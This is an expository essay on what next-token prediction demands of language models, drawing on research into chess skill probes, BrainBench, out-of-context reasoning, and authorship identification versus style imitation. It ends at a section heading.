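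In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for an estimate of the players' skill inside networks trained only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, with no ratings included. He fitted a linear classifier to the internal state between the 25th and 35th turns to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for his larger network and 69.3% for a network of the same size with random weights. Estimating the exact rating was much harder. The average error was 150 points, against 215 for the random network, partly because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900.

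He then checked whether the network uses this information. He subtracted its average internal state over 2,000 games by weak players from its average over 2,000 games by strong players. The result was a list of numbers representing skill, which he added to or subtracted from the internal state while the network played. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the larger network normally scored 69.6%, counting a draw as half a win. Subtracting the skill numbers cut this to 11.9%, and adding them raised it slightly, to 72.3%.

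Adding the skill numbers helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. A plausible reason is that random moves look like those of very weak players, so a network that predicts the next move will predict a weak one. Karvonen's classifier labelled 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which fits this explanation. A similar inference may explain why language models continue flawed code with more flawed code.

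Random openings therefore hid some of the network's ability, but it seems to have played close to its full ability in ordinary games. In a separate test, it scored 64% against a version of Stockfish that Karvonen estimates at about 1300, which implies a rating of roughly 1400 for the network. The average rating in its training games was 1690. Unlike the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on weak players, this network was weaker than most of the people it had learned to predict. Karvonen suggests that this is why adding the skill numbers helped so little in normal play.

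## Facts the author never states: case notes and experimental results

Authors sometimes write down what they observe. A nurse records a temperature, an astronomer records the position of a planet, and a neuroscientist reports what the mice did. Each of them only has to look and write it down, while a predictor who has read the text so far has to work out what they will see.

### The ammonia reading

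In *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a hospital report on a patient who became confused and developed tremors on the third day. The report continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be", and a model has to predict the next word. Ammonia builds up in the blood when the liver fails to clear it, and too much can cause both symptoms. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70%, "normal" 20%, and other words 10%, but the next word is "normal".

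The doctor could copy the word "normal" from a laboratory result, but the model had to guess it. The model's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 bits if the word had been "elevated". Training then slightly strengthens whatever in the model favoured "normal". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained on enough reports will make some diagnoses better than most doctors.

One normal reading doesn't show that 70% was too high, however. A language model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. After each token of training text, log loss pushes the score of token $i$ in proportion to

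$$\mathbf{1}[i = y] - q_i$$

where $y$ is the token that came and $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. The first term is 1 for the token that came and 0 for every other token. Each report that continues with "normal" therefore pushes that word's score up by 0.8 units, and each report that continues some other way pushes it down by 0.2. If 20 of 100 similar reports say "normal", the pushes come to 16 units up and 16 down, and the forecast stays where it is. If 30 of them do, the totals are 24 up and 14 down, and the probability of "normal" rises.

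Training therefore teaches the model the right frequencies. To do better, the model has to use details in the earlier notes that distinguish one patient from another. Suppose half of these reports mention liver disease, and the reading is elevated in 95% of that half and 45% of the rest. A model that ignores the patient's history and always predicts a 70% chance of an elevated reading has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that uses the history has an average loss of 0.64 bits. Knowing that liver disease is linked to elevated readings therefore reduces the loss by about a quarter of a bit per report.

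### A disease that nobody understands

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* credits Yudkowsky and Soares with a harder version, in which the doctors don't understand the disease. They note that patients who farm bats arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. The doctors only have to write down what they see, but a predictor has to predict the fever from the bat farming and the cough.

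A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". The post argues that a model that keeps getting more accurate must at some point build a theory of the disease, which could also predict which medicine will help. But a model could also lower its loss by storing how often a fever followed each combination of details. The two models differ when the combination is new. Suppose the fever always comes nine days after contact with the bats, and the notes record the date of contact. A model that has learned the nine-day interval can handle dates it has never seen, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for every pair of dates.

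A good test therefore uses cases where association and understanding give different answers. In a small example from the post, an old Llama model was asked how many faces each half has if you cut a cube in two. It answered three, presumably because three is half of six. Each half of a cube cut straight across has six faces, and the post reports that a modern model gets this right.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the "stochastic parrot" objection, that models only repeat likely sequences of words, by pointing to programs that did work that way. These programs chose each word based on the two or three before it, and when trained on Jane Austen they produced grammatical-sounding nonsense. The comparison shows that current models do much more than count short runs of words, but they could still be relying on richer associations, such as one between bats, coughs and fevers across a whole page.

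A new disease also has few written records. Training on one report changes a model only slightly, so it would probably learn little from fifty reports alone. It would predict better by drawing on what it learned from more reports about similar diseases.

### What the text leaves out

The ammonia reading and the cause of the fever are missing from the notes for different reasons, and a fact can also be missing because the author preferred not to mention it.

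| What the text leaves out | Example from the case notes | What the predictor needs | Why uncertainty remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the author knew | The patient drinks heavily, and the doctor has tactfully not written it down | The ability to infer the fact from its effects on the wording | Different facts can lead to the same words |
| Something the author was about to observe | The ammonia reading | Knowledge of how such readings come about | The notes don't include everything the reading depends on |
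| Something nobody knew | Why the fever follows contact with bats | A pattern that nobody had worked out | The records may be too few, or the outcome may depend partly on chance |

A doctor who knows about the patient's drinking may write later sentences differently. For example, the doctor may prescribe thiamine, a vitamin that heavy drinkers often lack. The predictor has to revise its odds when such signs appear, as it did with the alarm's hidden regime. If the fact never affects the wording, the predictor loses nothing by not knowing it.

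What doctors choose to mention also affects the ammonia example. Suppose they test 100 patients and half have elevated readings. They write up all 50 elevated readings but only 21 of the normal ones, because a normal result often seems not worth mentioning. About 70% of the readings in the reports are then elevated, so a model that gives an elevated reading a 70% probability is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text. But 70% would be a bad estimate of how many patients had elevated ammonia, because only half did. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) gives a related warning about models trained on millions of health records. They generate plausible timelines from past patterns, but their probabilities may not match reality unless someone checks and calibrates them.

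The model that writes the best-rated replacement for a missing passage may also not be the one that comes closest to what the author wrote. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages and asked 20 open models to fill the gaps. They measured how closely each answer matched the original wording and had GPT-4.1-mini rate its quality out of five. With moderately detailed instructions, Llama-3.3-70B tied for the closest match but had the third-lowest quality rating, 3.65. Gemma-2-2B, a far smaller model, had the highest rating, 3.99, though its answers were further from the originals. The differences are small, and overlap in wording is a crude measure of whether a model recovered the right facts.

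### Brahe's notebook

A record of something nobody could explain fits both of the last two rows of the table. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who carefully recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Johannes Kepler later used these records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never worked out. They imagine a model that has read only texts from before 1602 and has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Brahe had to observe Mars and write down where it was, but the model would have to predict when Mars will appear to stop and move backwards across the sky.

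This is a better example than the web pages with hashes, because partial progress improves the score. Suppose the model can at first only place Mars within a range of four degrees, with every position equally likely. Each time it halves the range, it saves one bit per observation, so narrowing the range to a sixteenth of a degree saves six bits on each position Brahe writes down.

Better forecasts of Mars don't require a better theory of planets, though. Ancient astronomers predicted planetary positions fairly well with combinations of circles and no idea of gravity. If two methods predict the journal equally well, they get the same log loss on it, even if only one would also work for a comet. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. They claim that nothing in the task limits a model to Brahe's level of understanding,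 and they leave open whether current models and training methods are good enough to exceed it.

Sometimes nobody knows a fact because the event hasn't happened yet. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that events such as elections have a high "irreducible error", and that trained people already predict them about as well as anyone can. Scott Alexander examined this in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, mid-2026). The programs he describes are mostly well-known assistants with added software that guides them through a long research process, so they do far more than predict the next token. In the forecasting site Metaculus's spring tournament of about fifty questions, people took the top two places and a program came third. Alexander judged that the best people and the best programs were too close to tell apart. He expects the next year or two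 to show whether programs level off there.

He also asked two of the programs for the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but no single outcome can confirm a forecast of 7%. Someone would have to collect many such forecasts and check that about 7% of them came true. A predictor in this position can aim only for odds that would pass this kind of check.

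### Real and altered results in neuroscience

Someone who has read only a paper's methods doesn't yet know the result of the experiment. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases", and they would also edit anything else in the abstract that would give the change away.

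Human experts read both versions and chose the one they thought was real. A model read each version separately, and the researchers treated the one with the lower perplexity as its choice. The background and methods are identical, so the choice depends on the altered words and the text after them. A model that gives "increases" a higher probability than "decreases" after a given description of methods does what the ammonia example requires.

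On a test where guessing would score 50%, fifteen language models averaged 81.4% and 171 experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%. Every model did better than the experts, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Base models did better than their chat-tuned versions. Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model to converse interferes with its ability to make scientific inferences.

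The papers might have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues checked this by comparing how well an ordinary compression program shortens each abstract with how well the model predicts it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict is probably memorised, as the Gettysburg Address seemed to be. The BrainBench abstracts showed no sign of memorisation. But for some models the researchers knew which articles had been in the training data, and the check gave similar results for those articles and for articles that had not been. So it may miss a paper that appeared only once in the training data.

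Their other two checks are stronger. Abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as preprints, were no easier for the models than those from later in the year. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts.

They then tested whether the altered sentences sounded odd on their own. The models did much worse when given only the sentence with the altered result. They also did worse when other sentences in the abstract came from different papers in the same subfield, so general neuroscience vocabulary wasn't enough. The models were therefore combining the result with what the abstract said about this particular study.

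This rules out odd wording as the main explanation, but not broader associations. A model may have learned that damage to one region usually goes with poor memory without learning how the region works. Luo and colleagues think that much of prediction in neuroscience may depend on many such weak signals rather than on a chain of deductions. If so, people who know the theory would have little advantage over a system that has read far more papers. The models and the experts also had difficulty with different abstracts. The correlation between a model's difficulties and the experts' averaged only 0.15, compared with an average of 0.75 between two models.

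*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) adds that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. This is less strange than it sounds, because the probability of a whole text can be built up in either order:

$$P(\text{methods})\,P(\text{result}\mid\text{methods}) = P(\text{result})\,P(\text{methods}\mid\text{result})$$

A model that has learned which methods and results go together can recognise the real abstract whether it reads the text forwards or backwards. The results on reversed text suggest that models can learn the links between methods and results in neuroscience in either direction, unlike the link between a message and its hash. They also suggest that a model doesn't have to follow a paper's argument in the order a scientist would.

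BrainBench is also limited as a test of forecasting because scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they choose background that leads up to it. A model could do well by predicting what the brain does or by noticing which result the background suggests. The human experts had the same hints, so the comparison with them is fair. But the 81.4% score may overstate how well the models would predict an experiment nobody had run. A better test would use study plans that researchers wrote before they had any data.

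Luo and colleagues also report that the models were calibrated, but in a weaker sense than log loss requires. They ranked the abstracts by the difference in perplexity between the two versions and found that the models were right more often when the difference was large. This shows that a model's confidence is informative, but not that answers with a stated probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

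### Clues scattered across documents

Sometimes no document states a fact, but many documents together imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could learn such a fact during training. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and further trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between these cities and others identified by name. A typical training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No example names the hidden city or its country.

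A distance from Sydney puts the city somewhere on a large circle. A distance from a second city usually narrows this to two places, and a third settles which is right. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them exactly with figures it had memorised, and they used only known cities at least 2,000 km away.

When asked afterwards which city the code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a typical food, they assigned 57% probability to the right answer, even though the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. They had no training items in the prompt and wrote out no reasoning. To check that the models weren't just naming famous cities, the researchers asked the same questions about the other code names. The models did much better than this baseline.

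Whoever wrote "16,900 km" knew that City 50337 was Paris. A model needed only the city's location to predict the number, but the models could also name the city and connect it, imperfectly, with what they had already learned about it. Their distances to far-away cities were off by 283 km on average, and they did worse on cities close to Paris, which should have been easy for a model that had fully learned which city it was.

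The other experiments help show how far word association could explain the results. In one, GPT-3.5 was trained on single flips of biased coins and had to tell a 70% coin from an 80% one. A model that predicts flips using the wrong one of these two biases loses only 0.04 bits per flip, and a confident answer takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but the researchers could correctly tell which of the two coins 22 of 24 models had trained on. This training does consist of counting, although stating the bias in words is a further step.

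In another experiment, each name stood for a hidden value of 0 or 1, and the training items gave only whether sums such as A + B + C were odd or even. No single sum of this kind reveals the value of A, but three together can. A + B + C, A + B + D and A + C + D add up to 3A + 2B + 2C + 2D, which is odd exactly when A is 1. If about half the names stand for 1, counting how often A appears in odd sums is almost useless. On average, the models gave 80% of the probability to the correct values, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the five experiments, this is the hardest to explain by association.

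A third experiment trained models on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14. The models could often write out the function in code, and could work out an input from an output although they had been trained only in the other direction. They also learned functions with unusual constants, such as adding 883, which are unlikely to have appeared often in their earlier training. They often failed on slightly more complicated functions. When the researchers removed the functions' names and trained the models on a mixture of two functions, the models performed poorly, though better than chance.

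GPT-3.5 mostly failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training items in its prompt and didn't let it write out its reasoning. They take this as a sign that the models had learned the hidden facts during training, rather than solving the problem by simple pattern matching when they answered. GPT-4, also an old model now, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Even so, the researchers called the ability unreliable and doubted that models of that time would show it in situations that matter for safety.

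### Learning a fact or selecting one

Later experiments found similar inferences from narrow data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century, though the training data never mentioned the date. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from reliable sources than unreliable ones when the rest of their training data agrees with the reliable ones, so they can learn which sources to trust without anyone labelling them.

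Wang, Engels and colleagues found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) that, in many such cases, further training had essentially added one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, whatever the input. Karvonen did something similar by hand when he added his skill numbers to the chess network. The added numbers push the model towards a general concept, which helps with the training task and with anything else related to that concept. Wang and colleagues also got the same kind of inference by training such a list directly, without the usual further training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended this to two more cases, including models trained to write insecure code, and in each a single list of numbers reproduced the full behaviour.

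This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model solves the geometry of City 50337 each time someone asks about it. During training, any change that makes the model treat the code name more like "Paris" improves its distance predictions, and the model already knows what people eat in Paris. The model still has to combine many documents to identify the city, so it isn't repeating a word association from the training data. But the training mostly selects a concept the model already has.

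The doctors with the bat farmers are in a harder position. If a new disease resembles a familiar one, a model could predict the next fever by using its concept of the familiar disease. If the pattern is one that no earlier text describes, like the shape of Mars's orbit in Brahe's time, the model would have to form a new concept from the records. Learning to add 883 and learning to work out hidden values from odd and even sums are small examples of learning something the models couldn't select from existing concepts, but both use arithmetic they already knew.

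## Identifying an author and writing like that author

Texts often appear without their author's name. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky claims that working out "exactly who's talking", in enough detail to predict that they'll say "mongo", seems like noticeably harder mental work than saying "mongo". Researchers have measured how well trained models recognise writers and how well they imitate them. If recognising a writer is harder, models should be better at imitation. Yet in 2026 an assistant named a journalist from 125 words of an unpublished draft, while in 2025 assistants wrote poor imitations of ordinary people's blog posts.

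### Inferring an author's traits

*Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on essays from OkCupid dating profiles. The model read about 300 words by each person and gave probabilities for five traits that the person had also stated on the site.

| Trait | Always giving the commonest answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
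| Over 30 or not | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

The researchers also scored GPT-3.5's probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the truth (lower is better). They avoided log loss because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a wrong answer a probability of 100%, which makes the loss infinite. On age, GPT-3.5 scored 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.50 it would have scored by stating the population's frequencies, even though it picked the right answer more often. It evidently found real clues but was too confident in them.

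The dating profiles are from 2012 and may have been in the training data. Accuracy on gender was 90% on the profiles and 80% on student essays too recent to have been in the training data. The students were writing on set topics instead of about themselves, which may account for the whole drop.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight personal traits from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Among the Llama 2 models, accuracy rose with size, from 51% for the smallest to 66% for the largest. The clues could be slight. In one illustration, GPT-4 identifies Melbourne from a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated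 with the city. After a commercial tool had removed place names and other personal details from the comments, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

Staab and colleagues assigned the traits themselves after reading the comments, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums, and kept only the labels they were quite sure of. The Reddit users did not confirm the labels. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers on traits those readers could work out, and it excludes people whose comments gave nothing away.

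### Choosing among known authors

Identifying traits like these takes only a few bits, and picking one author out of eight takes three. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, identified authors using only log loss. They trained a separate small model from scratch on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, using about 643,000 tokens per author and holding back one book from each. They then measured every model's loss on the held-back books. In all ten repetitions with different samples, the model trained on the right author had the lowest loss.

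The author takes the place of the alarm's hidden regime. If $x$ is the text and $L_A(x)$ is the total log loss of author A's model on it, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log_2\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = \log_2\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + L_B(x) - L_A(x)$$

Each bit by which A's model predicts a text better than B's doubles the odds that A wrote it. A difference of a tenth of a bit per token, too small to notice in a sentence, adds up to about 100 bits over 1,000 tokens. This calculation assumes that each model gives its author's true probabilities. These models don't, but a whole book provides so much evidence that the comparison can still identify the author despite large errors.

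Stropkay and colleagues also applied the method to the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name but which scholars now credit to Ruth Plumly Thompson. Thompson's model had the lower loss. To find out how the models told authors apart, the researchers trained new ones on altered text. Models trained only on content words reliably separated six of the eight authors from the rest. Those trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", separated five, and those trained only on parts of speech separated three. Vocabulary and subject matter therefore helped, but so did the small words that authors rarely think about.

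The test is easy because it has only eight candidate authors, some of whom lived a century apart, and gives the models a whole book to judge from. The models' small size is more informative. A network trained on well under a million tokens probably imitates Dickens poorly, yet it can tell Dickens from Melville without fail.

### Naming a writer from unpublished prose

An assistant asked to name an author isn't given a list, so the candidates include every writer it learned about in training. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has published online for her whole adult life, tried this in April 2026 and reported the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 words from a draft political column. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude also named her from a school progress report,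 a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend who repeated the tests on another computer got the same result.

The same model has identified other writers. In Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), the journalist Megan McArdle reports that it named her as the author of two unpublished novels, after 1,441 words of a romance she had begun almost 20 years before and 1,132 words of a later science fiction story. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model also identified its writer Tom Chivers from a passage of his 2019 book, although it may have trained on that book. In *claude knows who you are*, a blogger who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities reports that the model identified him from recent posts on his site.

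Claude did not identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. When she gave it messages that one of these friends had written in a chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, one of whom was Piper. She suggests that people pick up habits of style from their circle. These accounts don't report how often the model wrongly names a well-known writer, so readers can't judge how much weight to give a correct guess.

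Another explanation, from a reader of The Argument, is that Piper plays this guessing game with every new model, and if accounts of it were in the training data, she might be a likely answer for Claude even before it reads the text. That would raise $P(A)$ in the formula above, so the model would need less evidence from the 125 words. This is plausible for Piper, but it doesn't explain as well why the model also named McArdle and a minor blogger.

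Piper also found that the reasons the assistants gave were often nonsense. For example, Claude claimed that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed. She concluded that the models were picking up tics in her prose and making up the reasons afterwards.

### Copying a writer

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate the writing of 400 people who were not famous writers. They gave each model five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, and asked it to write the sixth in that person's style. Each model did this more than 40,000 times. The researchers judged the results with several programs and no human judges. One program had been trained on the 400 people's real texts to predict which of them wrote a new text.

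The table shows how often the right author was among that program's top five guesses. The imitations are by Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

| Kind of text | Candidate authors | Real texts | Imitations from five samples | Texts written from the summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |
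| Blog posts | 100 | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |

The last column shows that the news results are less successful than they look. Journalists tend to cover distinct subjects, so the summary alone is nearly enough to identify the author, and the five samples add less than five points. The samples helped more on blogs and forums, but the program still recognised real posts more than twice as often as imitations.

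A second program tested whether an imitation and the real text had the same author. It classified at most 21% of any model's imitated blog posts as a match. But it also matched about 94% of the news articles that models had written without seeing any samples, so a match is weak evidence of similar style. The third test used GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text. It classified at least 99% of the real texts as human, but only 19% to 54% of Gemini's imitations, depending on the kind of text, and less than 1% of GPT-4o's for everything except emails. Wang and colleagues warn that GPTZero may be especially good at detecting text from OpenAI's models. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference on any of the tests.

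Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, got a far more favourable result from a different test. They gave five open models the first half of an academic essay and asked them to continue it. A program that predicts whether two passages have the same author accepted between 96.9% and 100% of the continuations. It accepted fewer than 7% of the essays that models wrote from only a statistical profile of the author's style, without a writing sample. Continuations stay on the essay's subject, which may have raised their acceptance rate, because some of the features the program compares are close to meaning.

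Even so, the models' texts were easy to tell from human ones by their perplexity. Measured with GPT-2, the human essays had an average perplexity of 29.5 and the models' texts averaged about 15 or 16, a difference of nearly one bit per token. Jemama and Kumar found no clear relationship between how closely a text matched the author's style and how predictable it was.

Programs were the judges in these experiments, but *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used human readers. It asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate programmes in creative writing, to write 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, and gave three language models the same task. The 28 writers, as expert judges, and 131 ordinary readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing where they came from. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, the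 experts preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. After the models were further trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the models' version 62% of the time. The ordinary readers preferred the models' writing in both conditions.

The human competitors were also imitating the author, so their loss to a model shows that people who write well in their own voices can find it hard to write in someone else's. It doesn't show that a model could pass for the author, whose own prose was not in the comparison.

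### Why a model may recognise a style it doesn't reproduce

Recognising a writer takes much less information than writing like one, because the text only has to match the right author better than it matches the others. Suppose a model of the true author has a loss 0.2 bits per token lower than a model of anyone else. Over 125 words, or about 165 tokens, that adds up to 33 bits, which is enough to overcome odds of eight billion to one. Picking one person out of everybody alive would be harder than this suggests, because some people's styles are much closer than that, as with Piper's friends.

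The same arithmetic applies to imitation. To fool a judge who knew a writer's true probabilities, an imitator would have to get nearly everything right. Even if a model had learned the writer's habits well, if its probabilities were still off by an average of 0.2 bits per token, the judge would collect 33 bits of evidence over 165 tokens and be practically certain that the text was an imitation.

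The models also had less information about the writer in the imitation experiments. Five samples from Wang and colleagues' study total 1,500 to 3,000 words, while Claude had probably trained on a large share of Piper's published writing. Claude also failed to recognize people with little public writing. No study here tested one model on both naming an author and writing like that author, so the evidence for a gap between the two abilities comes from different models working on different people.

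Some of the difference comes from how the researchers ran the models. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the models always wrote the most likely token and others could reproduce the results. If a blogger opens one post in three with a joke, a model may learn that frequency exactly and still never open with one. Temperature alone could therefore make a model's prose more predictable than the author's.

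Post-training probably has a similar effect. It teaches an assistant a style of its own, and Wang and colleagues found that imitations often reverted to a generic tone. Further training on an author's books may improve imitation partly by weakening that style and partly by teaching the model more about the author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon changed both at once, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

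The verdict also depends on the judge, and a text that satisfies one judge can fail with the others. A program trained to tell human authors apart isn't trained to detect the regularity of machine prose, and a detector of machine prose doesn't measure how closely a text resembles a particular person's writing. Readers may prefer a passage because it is easier to follow, which was one of the reasons ordinary readers gave.

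### Whether this contradicts Yudkowsky

At first sight, the results count against his claim. Models seem to identify a speaker easily but have trouble imitating one. The clearest case is the small networks trained on novelists, which recognise their authors perfectly and need very little ability to do so. If "working out who is speaking" means choosing a name or guessing a trait, the claim is wrong.

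Yudkowsky was writing about recognition "to that degree", meaning in enough detail to assign 20% probability to "mongo". A name supplies at most 33 bits of information, and it doesn't include what the person is thinking at the moment. Knowing that Piper wrote a column narrows down its next word only a little.

The imitation experiments include the step that he considers hard. To write a convincing post as a blogger it has never come across, a model must first infer from five samples what sort of writer this is. Poor imitations may therefore be a sign that this inference is difficult, as he claimed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results fit that reading, since models trained on everything an author had written did much better. But they also fit the explanation that further training weakened the assistant's usual style, so the evidence from assistants leaves his claim untested.

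A base model would make a better test because it uses the same probabilities to predict a writer and to continue the writer's text. If it has learned that a blogger opens a third of posts with a joke, at a temperature of 1 it will open about a third of its imitations that way. Errors can still build up as the model reads its own output, but it has no assistant style to interfere with the imitation. Even a base model could be good at naming an author and bad at predicting the author's next sentence, because those are different predictions.

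*Language Models Model Us* reports that the base version of GPT-4 identified Gwern, a prolific pseudonymous essayist, as the author of a 300-word comment, with a probability of 92%. We can't tell from a single comment, by someone whose writing is all over the web, whether 92% was a reasonable figure.

To compare recognition with imitation, the same base model would have to do both for the same people, using text they wrote after its training ended. The sample would need some writers who have published many words and some who have published almost none. The model would continue real openings at a temperature of 1, and a judge who knows each writer well would try to tell its continuations from the real ones. Models trained on one author, like those of Stropkay and colleagues, could help with the judging if they were much larger.

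To separate identifying an author from writing like them, researchers could measure the model's log loss on a writer's next few hundred words twice, once after it has read only the opening and once after it has also read much of the writer's other work. The drop in loss estimates how much of the loss came from not knowing the author. If the drop is large and the model's continuations become convincing, identifying the author was the hard part. If the continuations are still poor, the model is failing to use what it has read, or the text depends on something in the writer's mind that no earlier writing reveals. *Language Models Model Us* proposes a similar measure for conversations, in which a model understands a person to the extent that it assigns high probability to what they say.

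Writers could take the test on their own forgotten drafts, reading the opening and betting on each next word, as Cover and King's players bet on each next letter of a stranger's prose. Such a writer would have the same vocabulary and habits as when writing the draft, and most of the same memories, but would no longer know what came next. The writer's loss would then estimate how hard the text is to predict for someone who shares nearly everything with its author except the thought behind it.

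## Whether trained language models predict from outside or follow the writer's steps

A language model continuing an argument could predict the writer's next sentence by going through something like the writer's steps. It could also predict that sentence by a method no writer uses, just as astronomers predict an eclipse without doing anything the moon does. Log loss gives both methods the same score if they produce the same probabilities. The training task therefore doesn't settle which method a trained model uses, and people who agree about the task have expected very different things of the model.

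### Three expectations

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky expects models to think unlike people because their task is different from being a person, and harder. He expects this even without considering that gradient descent (the many small adjustments that train a model) works differently from natural selection.

The pseudonymous writer janus, who popularized the word "simulator", compares a trained model to the laws of physics. Training teaches the model a rule for how texts unfold, and sampling applies the rule repeatedly, as physics turns each state of the world into the next. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule for switching the cells of a grid on and off produces patterns called gliders that move across the board. The rule isn't itself a glider and has no goal for where gliders go. Similarly, a character with goals and opinions can appear in a model's text and disappear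 when the scene ends, while the rule stays the same.

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, retells a story that janus uses about someone who asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. In both cases the model was continuing a text, and only the text about the super-smart AI called for a smart answer. For this reason janus objects to judging a model's knowledge by one reply, which is like saying that the laws of physics failed an exam because a student did.

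This view conflicts with Yudkowsky's less than the last line of his post suggests, because it describes what happens when a program samples from a model and leaves mostly open how the model computes each token. A model could continue texts correctly by re-enacting the writer or by some shortcut. Janus also acknowledges that the comparison with physics is loose in one respect. The laws of physics act on the complete state of the world, while a page of text leaves out the writer's private state and much else.

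Kulveit expected language models to use both human and inhuman methods. He argued that people and models have limited computing power, and that neither tries to predict as well as unlimited resources would allow. Each uses its computing power where that reduces prediction error most. Doing what a person did is sometimes the way to predict them that takes the least computation, but sometimes a method no person would use takes less.

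In arithmetic, the amount of computation needed to predict a writer can depend on the text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. The writer might put down 347 × 8 = 2,776, then 347 × 20 = 6,940, then the total, 9,716. The model can predict each line with little computation by following the same steps, because each line depends on the lines above. If the page gives only the answer, and the model predicts it one digit at a time, it can get the 9 by rounding the problem to 350 × 28, which is 9,800. It can get the final 6 from 7 × 8 = 56. Only the middle digits require most of the multiplication.

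The line-break study in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives an example of a method that uses little computation and that, as far as anyone knows, is unlike anything people do when they type. Claude tracks its position in a line using six dimensions, and Alexander tentatively explains why. A separate internal feature for each position would take about 100 features, while a single value that rose along the line would be too hard for the model to read precisely. Six dimensions is a compromise between the two.

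### Christiano's test

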